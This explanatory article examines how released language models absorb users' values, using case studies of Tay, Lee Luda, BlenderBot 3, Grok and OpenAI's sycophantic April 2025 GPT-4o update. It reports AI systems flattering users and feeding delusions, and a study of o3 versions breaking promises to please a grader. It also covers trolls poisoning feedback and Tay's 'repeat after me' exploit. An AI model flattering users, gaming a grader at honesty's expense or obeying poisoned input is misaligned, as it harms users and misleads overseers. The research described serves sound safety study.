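# How released language models take on their users' values, and what this means for ethics and control

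## What does it mean for a released model to learn its users' values?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. After a company trains, tests and releases a model, its users can still shift what it says about politics, morals or their own plans. The company can use their ratings to train the next version, the product can store notes about them, and what they write in a conversation affects each answer. A model that works as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, may also rewrite its own instructions after a user corrects it.

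People often describe all of this as a model "learning" its users' values, though the events are very different. Some affect one person for an afternoon, while others change the answers everyone gets.

### Weights, training and context

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes a model as large sets of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them. During training, the model has to complete sentences such as "Instead of turning left, she turned ...". Its first guesses are close to random, but they improve as training repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly over millions of sentences. Changing the weights changes the model for everyone who uses that copy.

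The first pass, pre-training, trains the model on books, websites and other large collections of text. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Static Models*, their survey of how models might go on learning, that a model fresh from pre-training can continue a text but cannot yet follow instructions or hold a conversation. Post-training teaches it to do both and shapes how it answers people. It usually begins with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, here instructions paired with good answers. Next, people or other models compare alternative answers to the same question. In the classic method, the developer trains a second model on these comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. The second model scores each new answer, and training uses this score, called the reward signal, to change the original model's weights so that high-scoring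 answers become more likely. The comparisons can come from paid annotators or from user feedback, meaning the ratings, follow-up messages and behaviour of ordinary users.

Context is the text a model reads when it answers, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any attached documents. It can change an answer completely without changing the model's weights. In a chatbot product, memory is information about a user that the product stores and adds to the context of later conversations.

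The weights of today's mainstream chatbots do not change with each chat, though many users believe they do. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it. Updates come in separate phases, in which the company collects feedback, fine-tunes a new version, tests it and releases it. Telling a model that it did a good job has no effect on its weights, as the news site Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out. When a chatbot seems to remember something, it is looking it up in a separate database. The article compares this to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his own body.

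Companies disclose little about how often they replace one model version with another, so users cannot be sure they are using the same model as the day before. Researchers are also working on models that update while in use. Google's Titans design, for instance, pairs a frozen main model with a small module whose weights change during use. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged that frontier models did not yet learn this way at scale.

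### Four routes from users to a model

**Retraining** is the only one of the four routes that normally changes the model's weights. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that ChatGPT improves by further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. Opting out covers only new conversations, and if a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. Business customers and developers who use OpenAI's API are opted out by default. The chats that shape the next version therefore come from people with personal accounts who left the training setting on and from people who rated an answer, rather than from a cross-section of its future users. The training affects everyone who uses the new version, including firms that contributed no data.

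Reversing this learning is hard because nobody can reliably remove one learned pattern from a model's weights. A company that dislikes the outcome must train the model again or roll it back to an earlier version.

**Stored memory** affects a single user, and it now relies less on users asking the model to remember things. According to *Dreaming*, a June 2026 product announcement from OpenAI, ChatGPT in April 2024 saved details mostly on a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip. A year later, it began to compile memories from past chats in the background. The 2026 system builds on that process and updates memories as time passes, so that a planned trip is later recorded as a past one.

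Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory made from it, and deleting the memory leaves the chat in place. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that a user who wants the information gone has to delete both, along with any copy in files or connected apps. According to the same help page, OpenAI may also use remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the training setting is on. A private note can therefore contribute, in a small way, to a version of the model that other people use.

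What a model learns in **the current conversation** affects only the person having it, and opening a new chat erases it unless some of it was saved to memory. This annoys people who want a lasting correction. In *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, the newsletter Gradient Flow complains that a user's correction rarely has any effect beyond that one incident.

**An agent's edits to its own notes and tools** are a response to that complaint. A self-updating agent rewrites its own instructions, memory or tools from experience. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) divides what such a system can change into its model, memory, tools and workflow, and *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) uses the same four categories. Changing the model means retraining it, while the other changes leave its weights alone. *Where Should LLM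 Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) describes memory-based agents that keep their weights frozen and pull reflections, strategies and past cases into their context.

That paper also repeats the common analogy of weights as long-term memory and context as short-term memory. The analogy fits a single chat better than an agent's notes, because a written rule can stay in use after the model that wrote it is replaced. *Learning on the Job* (The Memory Company, 2026) tested a system that turns verdicts and corrections into plain-language rules and retrieves them for later tasks. The test used one store of rules built with Mistral Large and another built with Claude Sonnet 5. Each model did better with the other's store than with no stored rules. A company may therefore be unable to remove an unwanted habit just by switching models.

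| Route | What changes | Who is affected | How long it lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on feedback or conversations | Weights | Everyone who uses the new version | Until the next retraining or a rollback | Retrain, or return to an earlier version |
| Stored memory | Information added to later contexts | One user | Until the user deletes it or the product revises it | Delete the memory and every source of it |
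| Current conversation | Context | The person in the conversation | Until the conversation ends | Start a new chat without memory |
| An agent's edits to itself | Notes, instructions or tools | Everyone the agent works for | Until someone removes the edit | Restore earlier notes and tools |

### Measuring a model's values

To say that any of these routes changed a model's values, one needs a definition that does not depend on guessing what goes on inside the machine. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, offer a workable one. They begin with questions that call for a judgment. "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" is such a question, whereas "What is the current immigration rate?" asks for a fact. The position a model takes in one answer is its stance: it supports, stays neutral on or opposes the topic. (The topic here is immigration, so an answer of "yes, close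 the gates" counts as opposing it.) The model's value on a topic is then the average probability of each stance over many questions and answers:

v(T) = average of [p(support), p(neutral), p(oppose)] over questions on topic T and the model's answers to them

The researchers took 550 questions on 11 topics, adapted from prompts that people in 75 countries had written. They had each model answer every question five times and used another model, GPT-4o, to estimate the probability of each stance. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 by hand and found 92% agreement.

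Value drift is a change over time in the stances a model expresses on such questions. Bhatia and colleagues introduced the term for shifts during training, but drift between two released versions can be calculated the same way. Suppose a model's spring version scores 0.20 for supporting immigration, 0.70 for neutral and 0.10 for opposing it, and its autumn version scores 0.10, 0.55 and 0.35. Subtracting the spring scores from the autumn scores gives a drift of −0.10 for support, −0.15 for neutral and +0.25 for opposition.

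This definition is limited because the questions include no information about who is asking. The scores therefore don't measure how the model answers someone whose opinions it has already read.

### Holding a value, mirroring a user, seeking approval

Operationally, a model holds a value if its stance stays roughly the same whoever asks and however they phrase the question. It mirrors a user if its stance shifts with that user's stance. It seeks approval if it represents what will earn a good rating or score and chooses its answer on that basis. Any of the three could produce the answer "yes, immigration should stop".

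Sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with or flattery of the user, overlaps with both mirroring and approval-seeking, but it is hard to say what counts as excessive. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) describes sycophancy as adapting output to please users even when the answer is flawed, and acknowledges that the line between this and ordinary personalisation is unclear. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) limit sycophancy to inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing a claim, preference or self-assessment when the situation calls for correction or resistance. They put claims that rest on faith or moral conviction in a separate category, because evidence alone cannot show whether they are true or false. Immigration policy involves both factual and moral questions. A model should correct a user's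 figures if they are wrong, but no fact-check can settle how much immigration a country ought to want.

Asking a question neutrally first helps to distinguish a model that holds a value from one that mirrors the user's. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses this test for factual questions, counting an answer as sycophantic agreement only if the model gave the right answer to a neutral prompt and then echoed the user's wrong claim. Value questions have no answer key, but the model's response to the neutral prompt still provides a baseline, and a change in its stance after the user states a view is evidence of mirroring.

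Approval-seeking is much harder to detect because it usually produces the same behaviour as good faith. If raters reward honest answers, a model that aims at honesty and a model that aims at high ratings will both give honest answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to distinguish these aims. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from partway through a training run without safety training, and fine-tuned copies on invented documents. One set of documents described a grader (the automated process that scores answers in training) that rewards finishing the task, and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. A late version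 broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

The percentages come from unreleased versions working on coding tasks, with approval given by an automated grader, so they do not carry over to a chatbot discussing politics with the public. The distinction behind them still applies. Under Højmark and colleagues' definition, a model seeks reward only if it represents the grader and lets its beliefs about the grader guide what it does. A model that merely acquired agreeable habits from past ratings does not meet this definition, so training on approval can produce a model that flatters users without seeking approval.

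Behaviour also gives limited evidence of a model's values. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that saying and doing are hardly distinct in pure conversation. When a person says one thing and does another, we usually give more weight to what they do. But when a model favours immigration in one chat and opposes it in the next, there is no separate action to compare with its statements, and nothing marks either one as its real position. Agents provide more evidence because they act, but that evidence is limited too. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) studied language-model agents with 36 behavioural profiles over 17,400 episodes. The agents' motivations could be inferred from their actions with 98–100% accuracy, but their underlying values often could not.

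### One opinion on four routes

Suppose a man tells a chatbot, week after week, that immigration should stop.

A model can mirror a user's opinion within a single conversation because the opinion is in its context. If a user says he opposes immigration and then asks whether his town should recruit nurses from abroad, the model may open with the costs and shorten the case in favour. This mirroring ends with the conversation, so a neighbour who asks the same question in a separate chat gets the model's usual answer.

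With memory on, the product may store the fact that he wants immigration to stop. A month later he asks for a summary of a party's election programme and does not mention immigration. The product still adds the stored note to the model's context, and the summary may dwell on border policy. He may never notice, because he has no other summary to compare it with. The model's answers to other users still do not change.

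His opinion could reach them through retraining. He gives a thumbs down to balanced answers and a thumbs up to those that agree with him, and these conversations join a very large pool. His ratings alone will barely change it, so the effect on the model depends on the pattern across all raters. If most of those who rate answers on immigration share his view, the next version may oppose immigration more often even when a stranger asks. This is value drift, and in the operational sense the model now holds a position closer to his. If raters on every side instead reward agreement, the new version may learn to oppose immigration with him and favour it with his neighbour, while a stranger who asks neutrally gets the same 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10 as before. A developer who tested only with neutral questions would then record no drift, although the model had changed for nearly everyone who states an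 opinion.

Finally, suppose he has an agent compile a daily news digest for his office, and he objects each time it includes an article in favour of immigration. The agent writes itself a rule to leave such articles out. Its weights haven't changed, and the underlying model would answer as neutrally as before if asked about immigration directly, without the notes. But his colleagues, who never expressed a view, now read a narrower digest. If the office switches to another company's model and keeps the notes, the new model will read the same rule. To restore the digest, someone must find and delete the rule and any filter the agent built to apply it.

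## What happened when chatbots took their cues from the public?

One person's opinion rarely reaches a model's other users, but between 2016 and 2025 four companies ran chatbots in which text from large numbers of people shaped the answers. Each bot made racist, antisemitic or otherwise bigoted remarks in public. The public's words reached each bot in a different way, and only one company is known to have retrained its model on what people wrote to it after release, although people often cite all four bots as machines that learned bigotry from their users.

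### Tay

Microsoft put Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The bot imitated a young American woman, and its website said "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to Spokane Public Radio (2016). A few hours after the launch, someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to the account and urged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language, according to a magazine history reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Tay was soon tweeting Holocaust denial and calls for genocide. Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after about 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. A week later the company accidentally put the bot back online during a test, and it tweeted about drugs before Microsoft shut it down.

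Tay produced much of its abuse by copying users, which required no learning. If a user told it to "repeat after me", it repeated whatever came next, and a press report in the AI Incident Database links many of the worst tweets to this function.

Tay also made remarks that users had not dictated. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it answered "It was made up", according to the encyclopedia entry *Tay AI Chatbot*. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes how Tay began by parroting users and ended up generating offensive tweets of its own. According to PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, the attackers skewed Tay's dataset by repeating abuse, and Tay then produced similar language unprompted in conversations with innocent users.

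In its statements, Microsoft neither confirmed nor ruled this out. The company first attributed the trouble to learning, writing in an email quoted by Snopes (2016), "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". It then blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised and took full responsibility for not foreseeing the attack, which he said had exploited a vulnerability. BBC's *Tay* noted that he did not say what the vulnerability was.

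Tay is the best-known case of a chatbot corrupted by its users, but Microsoft never disclosed whether its weights changed during those 16 hours, whether it added users' tweets to a store of possible replies, or whether it only read them as context. The Holocaust answer is compatible with all three, and it could also have come from text Tay was trained on before launch. The surviving tweets are uncertain evidence too. A Washington Post journalist suspected that Microsoft's staff had started editing them during the day, because Tay gave several people almost identical replies in favour of gender equality.

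Tay also seems to have had no list of words to block, such as "Hitler" or "genocide", though chatbots of the time usually had one. Such a list would have stopped many of the dictated tweets, but not "It was made up", which contains no offensive word.

Microsoft hoped that Tay would repeat the success of XiaoIce, a similar bot it had released in China in 2014. Millions of young people there exchanged messages with XiaoIce. In a comparison of the two bots, Santa Clara University quotes a New York Times report that people often turned to XiaoIce when they had lost a job or had a broken heart. The contrast suggests that the users and the setting matter as well as the software, but the country, language and platform all differed, so the comparison doesn't establish which difference was decisive. The audience is one plausible factor, because people confiding in XiaoIce had nobody to impress, while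 someone who got Tay to tweet something vile could show it to all of Twitter.

### Lee Luda

The South Korean company Scatter Lab gave its chatbot Lee Luda (also written Iruda) the persona of a 20-year-old student. The chatbot attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in less than a month. In early January 2021, users complained that it made racist, homophobic and ableist remarks.

Scatter Lab built its chatbot Luda from users' private messages. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* describes what the country's privacy regulator found. The company had collected the messages, which came from the messaging service KakaoTalk, through two earlier apps, Text At and Science of Love. It trained Luda's model on about 9.4 billion of them from 600,000 people, without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers and addresses. It also put 100 million messages by women in their twenties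 into a database, from which Luda selected its replies.

When Luda insulted a minority, it was probably sending a sentence that a real woman had once typed to a friend or partner. That sentence may have been a joke, a quotation or a sincere opinion, and the bot sent it to a stranger without the original conversation. The words came from customers of the older apps, who may never have chatted with Luda. Because the training on user conversations took place before release, Luda started out with the public's prejudices rather than drifting toward them.

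The regulator opened its investigation on 12 January and announced on 28 April that it had found eight violations of the privacy law. Scatter Lab had relied on a clause about "New Service Development" in the older apps' terms, but the regulator held that users could not have foreseen from that clause that their messages would go into a chatbot. The company had also posted AI models on GitHub, a site for sharing code, along with 1,431 messages that revealed first names, places and relationships.

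Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) reports a penalty of 103.3 million won (about $92,900), made up of a 55.5 million won surcharge and a 47.8 million won fine. That is roughly 15 US cents for each person whose messages trained the model. The violations all concerned personal information, so none of the penalty was for the remarks about minorities. A company that got proper consent and removed the names could have built a bot with the same prejudices without breaking these rules.

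### BlenderBot 3

Meta released BlenderBot 3 on 5 August 2022 to study how a chatbot could learn from the public. Adults in the United States could talk to it on a website, mark each reply with a thumbs up or down, and give a reason for a thumbs down. The model could search the internet and store memories of a conversation.

By the end of its first weekend, Meta's chatbot had repeated antisemitic stereotypes and claimed that Donald Trump was still president, as Hearing (2022) reported in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot*. Meyer (2022), in *'It is painful to see some of these offensive responses'*, noted that the chatbot's opinions of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, ranged from "a good businessman" to "too creepy and manipulative", depending on who asked.

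These remarks cannot have been learned from that weekend's visitors, although they reminded reporters of Tay. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), the model's technical report, explains in a footnote that the model "is not updated online" and that Meta would retrain it in large batches later. Its remarks in August came from its earlier training, which included Reddit discussions, and from whatever its searches and the current conversation added.

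Unlike Microsoft, Meta kept its bot running. In a note added to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Meta's research head Joelle Pineau called some replies "painful" but argued that public demonstrations were needed to build better systems. Users had flagged about 290 of 260,000 messages (0.11%) as inappropriate. That probably understates the problem, because paid annotators later judged 1.1% of a sample of the bot's messages inappropriate, while users had flagged 0.1% over the same months.

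Meta went on to collect more than 353,000 conversations with its chatbot and 155,000 pieces of feedback. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 30% of participants were hostile, trying to trick the bot or sending it toxic messages. The bot replied inappropriately 0.6% of the time in ordinary conversations and 2.4% of the time in hostile ones. Its weights were the same in both, so most of this fourfold difference presumably came from what the hostile users had written. Publicity also seems to have increased hostility, since hostile conversations were much rarer in a small trial before the press coverage.

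Any company that trains on user feedback needs a way to discount people who give it in bad faith. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested several methods in a small simulation. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts messages into safe and unsafe, on about 200 messages labelled by simulated users. Half of these users were honest, and the other half were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

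The most successful filter held back one part of the data at a time, trained a model on the rest, and compared the model's predictions with the users' labels in the held-back part. If too many of a user's labels didn't match the predictions, the filter removed all of that user's data. For everyone else, it removed only the labels that didn't match.

| Training data | Classifier's error rate |
|---|---|
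| Honest users only | 4% |
| Half trolls, no filter | 31% |
| Half trolls, each message judged separately | 19% |
| Half trolls, users and messages both judged | 12% |
| Half trolls, all troll data removed with perfect knowledge | 8% |

The results favour looking at a user's whole record, since trolls tend to be repeat offenders. A gentler variant does this with a weighted average:

score of a message = α × (its own trustworthiness) + (1 − α) × (average trustworthiness of the same user's other messages)

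Suppose α is 0.5 and a message scores a fairly trustworthy 0.6 by itself, but its author's other messages average 0.2. Its combined score is then 0.4, so a filter with a cut-off of 0.5 would discard it. On 81 real BlenderBot conversations, this variant found bad messages more accurately than judging each message separately did.

The filters failed against what Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls, who submit only subtly offensive messages and label them all as safe. The error rate was 21% without a filter, and the filter that had done best elsewhere raised it to 28%. The data contained no correctly labelled messages of this kind, so the model could not learn that the labels were wrong. This matters for feedback poisoning, in which people use ratings to plant a false claim or bad behaviour in a model that others use.

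Feedback about values poses a further problem, because the filter treats users as suspect when they disagree with a model trained on everyone else's feedback. That is reasonable for insults, because most honest people agree about them. On immigration, an honest minority could look just like a group of trolls, and the filter would then push the model further toward the majority's opinion. Ju and colleagues did not test this, and left open whether errors would build up or correct themselves over repeated rounds of learning.

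Xu and colleagues used the public's conversations to train a new version, BlenderBot 3x. Paid annotators judged 94.4% of its replies good and 0.4% inappropriate, compared with 85.3% and 1.3% for the original. The test used conversations that Meta considered safe, so these figures describe ordinary use rather than attempts to provoke the bot.

Producing this gain took much more than the public's ratings. Xu and colleagues first trained reward models, which predict whether people would call a reply good. One trained on 94,428 ratings from the public was right 80.7% of the time, and filtering out suspect users raised this only to 82.0%. Another, trained on just 22,928 ratings from paid annotators, reached 88.8%. Combining the annotators' ratings with the filtered public ones gave 89.2%. By this measure, the public's ratings added little once Meta had paid for careful ones, although the public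 still supplied the conversations that the annotators judged.

In experiments on a smaller version of the bot without that help, training it to imitate the public's own messages made its replies worse. Training it on replies that the reward model scored highly made them better overall but no safer. In the most hostile conversations, 59.8% of its replies were safe, compared with 64.2% before. The researchers raised this above 99% by adding examples in which the bot answered dangerous messages by offering to change the subject, and others that discouraged it from doing so in harmless conversations. The bot's safety in hostile conversations therefore depended on training its developers had designed, not just on the public's approval.

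The two studies show that a company can improve a chatbot by retraining it on feedback from a partly hostile public. This is evidence against the idea that such a model must take on the worst of its users. Neither study measured whether the bot's political or moral opinions changed, so they do not show whose values the improved chatbot expressed.

### Grok

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies publicly to people who tag its account on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

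xAI published an unusually specific explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, it had changed some of the code that feeds Grok on X, and the change brought back a set of old instructions, as The Post Millennial quotes the company. The code was live for 16 hours. By Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, xAI froze Grok's account on X that evening, while people could still use the bot in private chats. This fits the company's claim that the underlying language model was not at fault.

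xAI's engineers then ran experiments to find which instructions had caused the trouble. Willison (2025) reproduces the three they identified:

- Grok should "tell it like it is" without fear of offending people who are politically correct.
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and "Reflect that in your response."
- It should reply like a human and keep the reply engaging.

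The company concluded that these lines led Grok to prioritize matching the earlier posts in a thread over answering responsibly. Because its developer had asked it to mirror users, Grok reinforced any hate speech those posts contained.

The influence on Grok came through its context, namely the instructions and the thread, and nothing in xAI's account suggests that users had changed its weights. The effects still went well beyond one person's conversation, because the same instructions applied across X, where a thread can contain posts by many people and be read by many more. One extremist's posts could set the tone of a reply that Grok addressed to someone else.

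Mirroring may not be the whole explanation. xAI was explaining its own failure, and it gave no figures for how much each instruction contributed. The line about political correctness set a tone that the company had chosen, rather than telling Grok to copy users. Grok had also caused scandals earlier that year that mirroring cannot explain, because it departed from what its users had asked for. According to PolitiFact, in February someone had manipulated it so that it would not name Musk when asked who spreads misinformation, and in May it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted.

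xAI had not retrained Grok, so it could fix the problem by removing the instructions and reorganising the code around them. The Decoder reported that the replacement instructions tell Grok to trust its own "knowledge and values", to avoid merely echoing consensus views and to assume that the media and posts on X are biased. These instructions discourage Grok from mirroring a thread, but they also steer it in a direction xAI chose.

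### How the four cases compare

| | Where the public's words came in | How soon the harm appeared | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Users dictated some tweets; the rest is undisclosed | Hours after launch | Microsoft withdrew the bot |
| Lee Luda | Private messages used for training and as replies, all before release | Within weeks of launch | The regulator fined Scatter Lab and ordered corrections |
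| BlenderBot 3 | Online text before release, then the current conversation | Days after launch | Meta kept it running and later trained a new version |
| Grok | Posts on X that its instructions told it to reflect | Hours after a code change | xAI removed the instructions |

All four companies wanted a bot that sounded like the people it talked to, and all four let text written by the public affect the bot's answers without an adequate check. The cases are usually cited as examples of users teaching a released model bigotry that then stays in its weights, but this isn't documented in any of them. It may have happened to Tay, but it did not happen to BlenderBot 3, whose documented retraining made it less offensive. The other two bots went wrong in other ways.

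How hard the offending text was to remove depended largely on where it was. xAI could delete a few lines of instructions within a day. Scatter Lab could take a bad sentence out of its database of replies, but it would have had to retrain the model to remove the influence of 9.4 billion messages. It also could not recall any copies people had made of the messages it left on GitHub for more than a year.

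How quickly people noticed a problem also depended on the kind of harm. Praise for Hitler is obvious to anyone who reads it, and users and reporters raised the alarm over all four bots within hours, days or weeks. A model that learns to agree too readily with its users is harder to catch, because those users may like its answers.

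## How did user ratings make ChatGPT too agreeable in April 2025?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, then withdrew it within days. The company had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users. Unlike the trolls who targeted Tay and BlenderBot 3, most of these users presumably rated answers in good faith, so a filter for dishonest raters would probably not have removed their feedback.

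### The update and its withdrawal

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The company monitored how people used the new version for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model reads before a conversation, because this was quick and required no training. On Monday 28 April it began rolling back to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Some people therefore had the faulty version for up to five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

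Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. One user jokingly proposed opening a cafe that served soggy cereal, and ChatGPT answered that the plan "has potential". OpenAI published no sample conversations, but it admitted that besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

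The Times identified almost 50 people who had gone through a mental health crisis while talking with ChatGPT. Three of them died, and nine ended up in hospital. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. The Times describes such conversations throughout the spring and summer, so a version that lasted five days cannot explain them all.

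The problem had started by March, when OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Chief executive Sam Altman later wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". The version that OpenAI restored in April dated from late March and was also too agreeable, though less extreme. Hill and Valentino-DeVries explain that OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

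### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI first blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback", then published a more specific explanation. During post-training, it scores each answer on several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

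OpenAI has not published the weights or explained what the primary signal measures, but a simplified version with two signals shows how this could happen:

total score = w × (primary signal) + (1 − w) × (user ratings)

Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal's weight, w, is 0.7, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.71 to 0.62, and training makes frankness more likely. If w falls to 0.5, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65, even though users' tastes haven't changed. The two answers tie when w is about 0.57. Several small changes could each leave w above that point on their own but together push it below.

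OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". It wrote that each change "may have played a part" and that the ratings had "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI could settle the question by training the same update again without the new signal and comparing the two versions, but it has published no such experiment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put more of the blame on the ratings, reporting that OpenAI's teams concluded they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

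It is also unclear whether training on user ratings was new in April. In its first account, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as part of how it normally teaches its models, but in its second it presented the ratings signal as new in the April update. The programmer Willison, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI seemed not to have used the ratings this way before, since it had collected them for years. OpenAI may have used them earlier in some other form. The March version was already too agreeable, so the new signal probably strengthened an existing tendency rather than creating one.

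ChatGPT's memory of users may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases, which the company did not describe, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. A model that tends to flatter could plausibly draw on stored notes about a user's ambitions or grievances.

Training on ratings can also make a model flatter users out of habit, so the episode doesn't show that GPT-4o was seeking approval. It is evidence of sycophancy but not of value drift, because OpenAI didn't publish any measurement of whether the model's stances on political or moral questions had changed.

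### How the update passed review

OpenAI's engineers had built many candidate versions and narrowed them down to a handful. The one they released, called HH internally, went through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it examined | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat and personality, using prepared questions | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best candidates |
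| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between answers, and usage | Users liked it and were more likely to return daily |
| Conversations with expert testers | Whether the model's behaviour felt right | Some thought it "slightly off" |

OpenAI's launch tests did not measure sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models' behaviour, discouraged it. The company was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the launch process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

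Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. According to three employees, that team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI had a more precise warning than it described publicly.

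OpenAI launched the update anyway because the trial users had responded well, and later described this as "the wrong call". Willison considers the biggest mistake to be trusting the automated tests and the trial over the testers. The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight, though. OpenAI has not disclosed how often testers have a bad feeling about a version that turns out to be fine, and a company that held back every version its testers felt uneasy about might release very little.

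In an A/B test, some users get the new version while others keep the old one, and the company compares the results. OpenAI compared ratings, preferences and usage. Training had just pushed the model toward answers that earn good ratings, so a more flattering model would do better in the test. The test could have caught a version that users disliked, but it could not separate a version that helped them from one that merely pleased them. Someone who asks about a business plan can tell whether the reply is encouraging, but they cannot tell from it whether the business will fail, and the test is over by the time they find out. A better test of the same kind would not have helped, because adding users would only have made OpenAI more certain that people liked the model.

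Counting how often people come back has a similar weakness. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not prove that heavy use caused the harm, since unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more, but it does make a rise in daily use poor evidence that a new version is good for its users.

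Within hours of launch, the public noticed the excessive agreeableness that the trial had not revealed. This was probably in part because people posted their conversations online, where others could read praise that was not directed at them. Some users also asked silly questions to see what the model would approve of. An average of private ratings does not capture how people react to praise given to others, or what users find when they test the model this way.

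### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to make sycophancy tests part of its launch process and to treat personality and other behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when trials look good. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its trials and offer some versions to volunteers first. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. OpenAI publishes system cards describing the safety tests of new models, and readers can use them to check some of these promises.

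OpenAI published results from its sycophancy test in August 2025, in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of messages likely to provoke a bad answer, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. The new default model scored 0.052 and the slower reasoning model 0.040. In an early trial on real traffic, sycophantic answers from the default model were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, so it is unclear how often users still received sycophantic answers. The baseline was the GPT-4o of that summer, and OpenAI has given no score for the version it withdrew in April.

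OpenAI reduced sycophancy by scoring answers to realistic conversations for it and using the score as a reward signal. It made this change in post-training, where the problem had arisen, because changing the system prompt has less effect. A model trained this way may learn to avoid whatever the score detects and keep subtler forms of agreement. OpenAI did not explain how much the scoring in its test differed from the scoring in training.

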